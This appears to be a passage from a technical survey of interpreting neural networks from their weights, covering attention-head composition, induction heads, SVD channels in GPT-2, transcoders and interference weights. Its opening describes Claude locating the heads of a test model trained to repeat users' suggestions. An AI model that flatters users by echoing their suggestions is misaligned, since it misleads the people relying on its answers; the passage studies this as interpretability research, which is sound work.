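In the test with the agreeable models, correct answers didn't establish that Claude had found the mechanism. From the weights, Claude identified the model trained to repeat users' suggestions in all six attempts, and each time it placed the behavior in a head in the last two layers. None of these heads passed Kundu's test of whether the head attended much more to the suggestion in the agreeable model. When Claude could see attention patterns, it named different heads, and all six answers passed. The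 original heads might still copy answers, which the attention test can't measure, and Kundu didn't ablate them. He also supplied the vocabulary and embedding, which may have made the task easier than in the original study. There were only three pairs of models, so guessing would get all of them right one time in eight.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same version of Claude on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The study wasn't meant as a replication, and most tests were run only once. Claude had no tools and was given no dataset or class names. It recognised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes, and correctly found that their output weights separate vehicles from animals.

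Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without otherwise changing the network. Claude found the group of vehicle outputs in its new position, but described the classes as if they were still in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array, which destroyed the network's accuracy, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, but with 45% confidence instead of 90%.

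A classifier of satellite images gave an even clearer example. The classifier was 99.57% accurate, but Claude described its six classes as animals. Claude correctly found that a feature responding to green supported output 4, but called that output "frog" when the class was trees. Claude also correctly inferred from statistics stored in other networks' normalisation layers that those networks had gone through only about three training updates. It struggled mainly with deeper computations and with assigning meanings, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be unrealistic for any reader.

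### Successful edits and what they test

Editing a network can test a reading of its weights only if the edit uses that reading. Kundu gave Claude a network that always pushed a car to the right, although the car had to swing back and forth to climb a hill. All five of Claude's edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. Claude correctly diagnosed that the output weights always favoured pushing right, but its edits added a known controller that pushes in the direction of motion. Four of the five switched off the trained units altogether. The repairs show that Claude can express a known method in weights, but they reveal little about how the original network worked.

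In the two studies, Astra and Claude also improved the mathematics scores of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. In this test, both could see the results of practice problems. After 50 batches, Astra's edit raised the score on 500 problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, and Claude's raised it from 6.7% to 58.1%. Astra removed a direction that two middle layers wrote to the residual stream. Claude scaled down all the logits, made "Wait" less likely, and made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely.

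Scaling the logits has the same effect as making the choice of each token more random, and Kundu found that this alone produced 28% of Claude's gain. Since such different edits both stopped much of the repetition, a higher score can't show which part of the network caused the repetition. Neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

### Conditions that made reading possible

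In the successful human readings, researchers began with a known task and a good idea of what structure to look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even within modular arithmetic, exact analysis is harder for other operations, partly because some have no known analytical algorithm. It therefore measures how concentrated the Fourier patterns are. This measure can track a network's progress but doesn't fully explain its method.

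Much of the remaining progress came from choosing a good basis. In modular addition, size became a useful guide to importance once Nanda and colleagues looked at whole waves instead of individual weights. Eigenvectors play a similar role for bilinear layers, as do codes for logical networks. Finding such a basis is harder when nobody knows the algorithm in advance. This is one reason to train weight-sparse transformers, whose few nonzero weights are meant to make individual connections easier to follow.

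The network was small enough for Nanda and colleagues to test the circuit on all 12,769 possible input pairs. Analyzing it still took a lot of manual work, even though it had only one layer and one task, and they expect larger models to require automated methods.

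## Routes between attention heads in transformers

Nanda and colleagues could read their network's weights after finding a good basis for them. Reading attention heads requires a similar step, because their individual weights can change almost completely without changing the model's output.

### Why single entries mean little

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a particular dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, would not change the model's behavior.

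We can also rescale weights inside each head without changing its attention scores. A head uses a matrix W_Q to turn the stream at the current token into a query, and a matrix W_K to turn the stream at an earlier token into a key. The score for the pair is the dot product of the query and key. If the query is (2, 3) and the key is (4, 1), the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If we multiply the weights that produce the first query entry by 100 and divide the weights that produce the first key entry by 100, the vectors become (200, 3) and (0.04, 1), but the score is still 200 × 0.04 + 3 × 1 = 11.

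This resembles rescaling a ReLU unit, but a head allows many changes besides rescaling. We can mix the query entries with one another in any reversible way, and if we change the keys to match, the head's output stays the same. The same is true of the values and the matrix that writes them to the stream. A large entry in one of these four matrices therefore means very little by itself.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

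The products of the matrices don't have this problem. Let x_d be the stream at the destination token, which gathers information, and x_s the stream at a source token, which supplies it. Both are rows of numbers, and biases are left out. The score is

score = (x_d W_Q) · (x_s W_K) = x_d (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_sᵀ = x_d W_QK x_sᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The model divides the scores by a constant and applies softmax, which gives the proportion of attention A_ds that the destination pays to each source. The head then adds this to the stream at the destination:

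output = Σₛ A_ds × x_s W_V W_O = Σₛ A_ds × x_s W_OV

W_V produces the values, and W_O writes the head's output to the residual stream. The QK product, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the OV product, W_OV, determines what it copies from there. Applying an invertible linear map to the queries and undoing it in the keys leaves W_QK unchanged.

GPT-2 small, the model that Punjwani and Heck built on, has 768 dimensions in its stream and 64 in each head. Each product is therefore a 768 × 768 table, but it can read from only 64 independent directions and write to only 64.

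The products W_QK and W_OV still depend on how we rotate the stream. We can remove this dependence by extending both routes to the vocabulary with the embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U. The table W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ gives a score for every pair of destination and source tokens, and W_E W_OV W_U gives each source token's effect on the logit of every next token. These tables have readable labels because tokens, unlike dimensions of the stream, have fixed identities.

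For a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, these tables and the direct path from embedding to unembedding describe almost everything the model does, although position and the rescaling before each layer add some complications. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found what they call skip-trigrams, which link a source token, a later destination token and the token predicted next. For example, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at".

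The weights also revealed a flaw. One table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head can't represent the three-way combination, so when it raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This explains an error that would look strange to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

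With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens. Scores for different destination tokens aren't directly comparable, because softmax normalizes scores only across the sources available to one destination. A weight can be zero because another head already does the same job.

Elhage and colleagues summarised each OV table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy. The researchers treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

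### Composition between heads

With two or more layers, a later head can read what an earlier one wrote. The virtual weights between them are the product of the earlier head's OV matrix and one of the later head's matrices. There are three kinds of composition:

- In query composition, the earlier head changes what the later head searches for. The product is W_OV¹ W_QK².
- In key composition, the earlier head changes what the later head can find at a source token. The product is W_OV¹ (W_QK²)ᵀ.
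- In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies. The product is W_OV¹ W_OV².

Value composition makes two heads behave like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token can together copy from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers could form a virtual head.

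To find the pairs that matter, Elhage and colleagues calculate a composition score for each kind of product:

score = ‖M₁M₂‖ / (‖M₁‖ × ‖M₂‖)

M₁ is the earlier head's matrix, M₂ is the later head's, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. If each matrix had rank 1, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads, so a perfect match would score 1.

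Two random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. In a stream with 768 dimensions, this baseline is about 1/√768, or 0.036.

Dividing by the norms makes the score independent of scale, which is useful for comparing heads but hides the size of each head's output. Making an earlier head's output a thousand times smaller would not change its scores, although its effect might disappear. The score also doesn't measure whether the earlier head attends to anything useful. Layer normalisation, the rescaling before each layer, adds a factor that varies with the input, so routes through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

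### An induction head, step by step

Elhage and colleagues used these scores to analyse a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Most pairs of heads showed little composition. The clearest exception was key composition between one head in the first layer and several in the second. The second-layer heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

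Suppose a text mentions the name Dursley, which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches a second "D". The model predicts "urs" as follows.

1. At the first "urs", the first-layer head attends to the previous token, "D", and writes information about it to the stream.
2. At the second "D", the induction head makes a query that searches for "D".
3. The key at the first "urs" now contains information about "D", so it matches the query, and the induction head attends to "urs".
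4. The induction head's OV product copies "urs", which raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

Without key composition, the query would match the first "D" instead, and copying that token wouldn't help. The induction head's attention pattern shows that the head attends to "urs", but not that an earlier head made this possible.

If this explanation is right, the table for the route from tokens to queries, and through the previous-token head to keys, should give high scores when the two tokens are the same. The OV table should also copy tokens. Both tables should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and for the induction heads they did. A high composition score doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the check isn't circular.

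The researchers also ran the model on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and the attention patterns helped them recognise what the heads were doing. They then ran it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right places, even though statistics about ordinary English could not have helped. To test value composition, the researchers fixed the attention patterns and removed the terms in which one head copies the output of another. This had only a small effect on the model's loss, consistent with the low value-composition scores.

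A bug in the researchers' software made the published diagram show a related quantity instead of the intended composition score. That quantity responds especially strongly to induction heads and filters out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows key composition with the previous-token head, so the main explanation holds, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

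Evidence from the weights therefore identified which heads to study and later supported the explanation of how those heads worked. But the model was unusually easy to analyse. In a standard transformer, MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, and their non-linear functions mean that weight matrices on either side can't simply be multiplied together.

### Narrow channels in GPT-2

The composition score works less well in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it on GPT-2 small, using heads that were already known to interact. Wang and colleagues had identified these heads in 2022 by studying unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, for example, the next word should be "Mary". Three kinds of head are important here:

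- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- Inhibition heads use this information to tell later heads to avoid the repeated name.
- Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The scores were mostly noise. Pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than a known head paired with a random one.

One reason could be that the score averages over everything a head reads and writes. Suppose an earlier head writes 64 directions and a later head reads 64, all at right angles and with a strength of 1, with only one direction in common. The product has a norm of 1 and each matrix has a norm of 8, so the score is 1/64, or about 0.016. That is less than half the random baseline, even though a clear channel connects the two heads.

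Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix by singular value decomposition (SVD). This expresses a head's matrix as a sum of 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction with a strength called its singular value. They then scored each component separately. In the example, the component that writes the shared direction would score 1/8, and the other 63 would score 0.

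The real heads showed a similar pattern. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) had a composition score with mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant component, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two. But no component stood out in the key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so the method doesn't work for every known connection. It also required knowing which heads to examine. The researchers could recognise much of the rest of the circuit by starting from a known inhibition component, but they judged this by eye.

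### Testing the channels

To test the components, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention head 9.9 gave to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the best-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

A more revealing test kept just one component in each inhibition head. With all the components in place, the average difference in attention was 0.7. Keeping only the component with the highest composition score left about 0.3, while keeping only the one with the largest singular value left 0.04. The size of a component is therefore a poor guide to this channel, and the match between two heads' weights is a much better one. *Small Singular Values Matter*, a 2024 analysis of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, gives another reason not to rely on size. It compares trained matrices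 with what theory predicts for random ones and finds signs of learned structure among the smallest singular values too.

The inhibition channel seems to carry a name's position rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's output direction. By changing the multiple, they could make the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, whatever the names were.

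Changes in attention don't necessarily change the answer, so the researchers also swapped the signals in the inhibition channel, a direction found from the weights, between pairs of almost identical prompts. This reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 97.5% and changed the model's choice in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised directly for this task did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%.

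Merullo and colleagues also tested the channel on lists. Each prompt named several objects, then all but one of them in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing object. By adjusting three inhibition components, they raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The experiment shows that the channel controls which object the model retrieves. Because they chose the adjustment according to the position of the correct answer, it doesn't show that the model could find the right object by itself.

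The largest component of head 8.3 had the strongest composition with head 9.9, but removing this component changed the difference in attention by less than 0.01. Ranking heads by their connection to head 9.9 would have put head 8.3 first, even though that component does almost nothing on this task.

The component might also matter elsewhere. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", for example, it attends more to an earlier "book" than to an earlier word for a food. In a small test, nouns that suited the verb received about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% for unsuitable nouns. Adding a large multiple of the component's output to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples. This is some evidence for a second channel, though much weaker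 than the evidence for inhibition.

Merullo and colleagues also couldn't calculate query or key composition for models with rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the QK product is different for every distance between tokens and there isn't a single matrix to decompose. Value composition is unaffected. In Pythia-160m, which uses these embeddings, they still found an inhibition head that relied mainly on one component, and an induction head with strong value composition into that inhibition head.

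### Following signals on a particular prompt

Composition scores describe possible routes, but a head may use different components on different inputs. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, add this information. They split the QK product by SVD and calculate what each component contributes to one attention score:

score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

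Here σₖ is the singular value, and uₖ and vₖ are the directions that the component reads at the destination and the source. The method includes biases by adding a constant entry to each vector.

Most of the 64 terms are small or cancel out. Franco and Crovella find the largest group of terms whose total is zero or less, treat it as noise, and keep the rest as the signal. For example, if the terms were 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would add up to −1 and count as noise. The signal would be 10 + 6 = 16, close to the full score of 15.

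In GPT-2 small, the signal usually consists of 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. When head 8.6 attends strongly to a token, it consistently uses about six components, while previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because it has to check whether two tokens are identical in every respect. When heads aren't attending strongly, they use quite different components. Heads also used few components on general text unrelated to the name task.

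Franco and Crovella use this to trace routes backwards. For each head that gives one token more than half of its attention, they measure how much each earlier head writes to the directions in the signal. They keep the smallest group of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total, then repeat from those heads. When they used the whole stream instead of the signal, so many heads appeared to contribute that the known connections were impossible to see.

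They traced 256 prompts this way, starting from three mover heads. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. The extra heads may be errors or parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed, and we can't determine which from this comparison.

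Ablation gives better evidence. Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal for one connection at a time, and performance fell for almost every connection they tested. Adding more of the signal improved performance. When they altered a signal only where the later head read it, the stream vector's length usually changed by less than 1% and its direction barely changed, so a very small part of the stream can affect performance. Connections with larger contributions generally had larger effects. Altering the input to one later head sometimes had little effect, probably because the model had other routes to the same answer.

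Franco and Crovella stress that their method requires running the model as well as analyzing its weights. The weights supply the directions, but which directions matter depends on the prompt. The method needs only one run per prompt and no altered prompts for comparison. It traces only attention heads, though, and leaves out the contributions of MLP layers.

In their next paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella ask more precisely which features cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens. In a summary of the work, they define the problem as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the attention wouldn't have happened. Because softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of the others, they measure a token's score relative to the average of the others instead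 of using the raw score.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this method and reports much less noisy circuits that explain the attention equally well. The signals it finds often fit a short description in plain language. The circuits are specific to particular prompts, so they lack some of the generality that made weights attractive.

### Why singular vectors might match features

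SVD always produces components, whether or not they mean anything, so their usefulness needs an explanation. Franco and Crovella suggest that if a head has to give a high score to a particular pair of vectors, the most efficient single component for doing so reads exactly those two directions. Training might therefore build components that match the features a head needs to compare.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tests this idea in a toy model with known features. The singular vectors came to align with the features during training. Early in training, many components contributed to the preference for a token, but later a single pair of features produced only one significant contribution.

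In a language model, a feature can't always match a single component. The singular vectors on each side of a matrix must be at right angles to one another, and a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 on each side. Features in superposition overlap, and there may be far more than 64 of them. Franco and Crovella therefore expect a feature to correspond to a small group of components more often than to just one. The heads they studied fit this expectation, but it also means that a single component may not have a clear meaning.

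### Reading weights as words

Another way to interpret a direction in the residual stream is to compare it with the vocabulary. Multiplying the direction by the embedding or unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction represents. These scores don't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis, because rotating the stream rotates the token vectors too.

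*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends the idea from the output vectors of MLP units to other parameters, including those of attention heads. It uses the vocabulary as a common set of coordinates for the whole model, so even a product of two internal matrices becomes a table of tokens. The same coordinates can help match parameters between separately trained copies of BERT that share a vocabulary.

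Millidge and Black applied a similar approach to singular vectors in 2022 and reported that the top tokens for a singular vector often form a recognisable group. Franco and Crovella note that earlier work of this kind could interpret the singular vectors of OV and MLP matrices, but not those of QK matrices. More recently, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes splitting MLP matrices into readable components in this way, without training a separate model to find features.

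A table of tokens describes the actual route from input to output in a one-layer model without MLPs, but only approximates it in a deeper model. A middle layer reads a stream that earlier layers have changed, and later layers may change or remove what it writes. Elhage and colleagues found signs that some heads and MLP units delete information from the stream.

A readable list of top tokens therefore doesn't show that the model uses the component to predict those tokens. As with other strong routes, the signal may never arrive or may cancel out later. The list may also look meaningful because related words have similar embeddings, so a direction that happens to lie near "Monday" will probably lie near "Tuesday" too. Comparing the lists with those for random directions would help rule this out.

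Conversely, the inhibition component in head 8.10 affects which name the model chooses, but there is no reason to expect its top tokens to reveal that, because it carries a position for a later head to read. A better test of a vocabulary reading is to remove the component on text where it is active and check whether the logits of its top tokens fall more than those of other tokens.

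## Routes between learned features, and weights that are only interference

The routes in the previous section ran through attention heads and left out the MLP layers. Transcoders allow routes to include them. A transcoder is a wide replacement for one MLP layer, trained to give the same output with only a few of its units active at once. These units serve as features and are usually easier to interpret than the original layer's units.

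### A fixed weight and a changing activation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use transcoders to trace routes between features in different layers. Each feature has an encoder vector e, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, the direction it writes to the stream. If x is the stream just before the layer, the feature's activation is

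a = ReLU(e · x + b)

and the transcoder's output is the sum of a × d over all features, plus a constant. Training penalises the squared difference from the MLP's real output. It also penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero.

Now take a source feature s in one layer and a target feature t in a later one. The stream that reaches t is a sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, and aₛ × dₛ is one of the terms. Since t takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector, we can work out each term's share separately:

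contribution of s to t = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The second factor is a virtual weight, which is the route's strength. It stays the same on every input, while the activation aₛ changes. If dₛ is (2, 1, 0) and eₜ is (1, −1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so an activation of 5 adds 5 to the target's total.

Sparse autoencoders, a more common tool for finding features, don't allow this split. They describe the activations before or after an MLP layer, so a route from one side to the other still passes through the original units, and the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that switches on a later feature in one text. Without a fixed weight, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also switch it on in another text.

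The formula is approximate. It replaces the real MLP with the transcoder, treats the rescaling before each layer as a constant, and describes the target's total before the ReLU, which matters only if the target is active. The method also follows routes through an attention head by including the head's OV matrix in the product. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it can describe what the head moves but not why it attends where it does.

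Replacing the source's decoder vector with a token's embedding gives the direct weight from that token to a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these weights a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are parts of European surnames, mainly Polish.

To avoid seeing only what they expected, the researchers picked random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out their meanings without reading any text that activated them. One feature received strong input from earlier features whose top tokens were semicolons. Through attention, it also received input from features for surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, which included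 "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This is good evidence because the guess came first. But the researchers had used activations from particular prompts to choose which of the many fixed connections to follow. Knowing which first-layer features are active also nearly reveals the words in a prompt, so in six further cases the researchers banned all of that information.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had traced this to one of the last MLP layers. They looked at fixed connections that run from first-layer features, through one attention head, to the features of that MLP layer. The strongest connections started at features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the model's about 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

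The researchers then kept only the features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. With fewer than 24 features, this preserved more of the behaviour than keeping the same number of original MLP units. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, because that feature raised all the years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer, so a route between its features can only approximate a route in the model.

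### Correcting for features that never meet

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million features for Haiku. Those 30 million features form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, and nearly every pair in different layers has some virtual weight.

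Many of these weights have no effect, since two features can have a large virtual weight between them and never be active on the same text. In the 18-layer model, for instance, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections are to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games.

One correction is to multiply each virtual weight V by a statistic about how often the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's activation over all tokens, but counts only those tokens on which the target is active:

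ERA = V × E[aₛ if aₜ > 0, otherwise 0]

E stands for an average over a large sample of text. Weak activations often have several meanings, so a second version, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more influence to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[aₛ × aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Suppose the virtual weight V is 2 and the sample has 1,000 tokens. The source feature has an activation of 3 on ten tokens, the target feature has an activation of 4 on 20 tokens, and both are active on five of the same tokens. ERA is 2 × (5 × 3)/1,000 = 0.03, and TWERA is 2 × (5 × 12)/(20 × 4) = 1.5. If two features are never active on the same token, both measures are zero, even with a virtual weight of 10.

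When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A feature about Ultimate frisbee and another that promotes game names remained, while many unrelated features dropped out.

However, activation statistics can affect TWERA more than the weights do. If V is only 0.1 but the source's activation is 30 whenever the target is active, TWERA is 3, twice the score of the connection above. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores. A ranking by TWERA may therefore reflect which features are active together as much as how the network connects them.

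Both scores also miss inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero, even though removing that connection would switch the second feature on.

Studying a narrow task also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without correction. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feed into features for sums that end in 5.

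That is a clear success for reading weights, although the researchers used activations to choose which features to include. It also shows that interpreting a connection depends heavily on knowing what the features at both ends represent. The researchers mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they had only samples of ordinary text. They corrected the label by testing the feature on every addition problem.

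For most other behaviour the group chose attribution graphs, which record the contributions between features on one prompt. An inactive feature contributes nothing, so its interference weights drop out of the graph. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes avoiding interference as the primary motivation for studying these graphs. The graphs can also include routes through attention heads, which fixed weights between features leave out. However, each graph covers only its own prompt, and the main reason to read weights was to cover behaviour across prompts.

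### Outliers confirmed by running the model

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object to TWERA because its scores depend on the text used to compute them. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It describes each transcoder feature in three steps, working from the earliest layer to the latest.

1. It computes the direct weight from every token to the feature and keeps the outliers. It finds them by z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other two models.
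2. It finds earlier features whose virtual weights to this one have a z-score above 3, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because a large vocabulary produces outliers by chance. If the weights followed a normal distribution, one or two of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

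The first step fails badly for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to forms of the word "all". Its strongest direct weights come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to the feature and don't activate it. On the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 to the feature, and a feature in layer 18, whose strongest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", contributed 8.03. WeightLens can therefore find the right description through the virtual weight between the two features.

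Running the model on single tokens can also reject good candidates. Another Gemma feature responds to Python code that draws charts. It has a strong, seemingly sensible connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it in isolation. WeightLens drops both and keeps "receptor", a token that does activate the feature and often appears in its strongest examples. The resulting description is correct but doesn't mention charts.

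Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with methods that describe a feature from the text that activates it most. They evaluated about 250 features per layer in Gemma, using a language model as the judge, on four measures:

- Clarity is high if text written from the description activates the feature.
- Responsiveness is high if natural text that matches the description activates the feature more than other text does.
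- Purity is high if the feature activates mainly on text that matches the description.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the described concept appear more or less often in the model's output.

WeightLens generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness, and the text-based methods scored higher on purity. Features often respond to more than WeightLens finds, as the chart example shows. Faithfulness was low for every method. The researchers suggest that models are redundant enough that changing a single feature makes little difference. The evaluation therefore supports using WeightLens to learn what activates a feature, but gives little evidence about how the feature affects the output.

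WeightLens produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share was especially low in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context. When WeightLens found no description, the text-based descriptions were usually poor too, so these features seem hard to describe by any current method. WeightLens needs no text dataset at this stage, but the transcoders were trained on activations, and the final check requires running the model.

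### How superposition produces interference weights

ERA, TWERA and WeightLens all assume that many virtual weights mean nothing. Olah and colleagues study where such weights come from in a small model whose correct weights are known. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The virtual weights between the features are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature, but this is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

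Suppose five features in two dimensions point in equally spaced directions, 72 degrees apart. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. A bias of −0.31 removes most of the interference. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others.

When features 1 and 3 are on together, each gets a total of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The output is therefore zero for both features that are present and positive for one that is absent. Such errors are rare if the features seldom occur together, as with the cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

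The main toy model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is on 2% of the time. It has 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful. The other 9,900 can't all be small. If every feature had a weight of exactly 1 to itself, the root mean square of the rest would be at least 0.2. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition, because overlap between the features forces the weights between them to overlap.

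Interference can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between an observed weight and an ideal weight, the one the model would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Under the second, the whole weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

These two definitions can disagree. Suppose a weight should ideally be 1 but is 0.8. Under the first definition it contains −0.2 of interference, while under the second it is a real weight, because removing it would do harm. The second definition is easier to apply to language models, since nobody knows their ideal weights.

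Training the toy model again from a different random start is another way to tell the two kinds of weight apart. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

Size alone doesn't reliably separate real weights from interference. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the plausible and implausible weights of a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn.

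Another experiment used two sets of features that were never active at the same time. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a connection between such features has no effect on the training loss, so training does little to keep it small. Some of the largest virtual weights in a network may therefore be large because they are never used.

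Olah and colleagues then tested low-compute ways to identify the real weights, which they defined as those whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They compared four scores against this standard: the size of the weight, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often the connection has any effect. For each score they measured precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights selected.

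They argue that recall is the wrong goal because some real weights matter much more than others. The results were much more promising when they measured the selected weights' share of the total loss effect, which suggests that the scores that take little compute mostly miss minor weights. But they added up the effects of removing weights one at a time and didn't test a model with all the rejected weights removed. They ask readers to treat the whole note like early results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

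Interference weights are still part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An unusual input could activate two features that were never active together in training, so that a large interference weight between them affects the result. Filtering out interference might therefore make ordinary behaviour easier to understand but mislead someone looking for weaknesses.

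### Expanding a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has 2.9 million parameters, with one layer of four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out biases and the usual rescaling before each layer, so the matrices along every path can be multiplied together. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder with 4,096 features.

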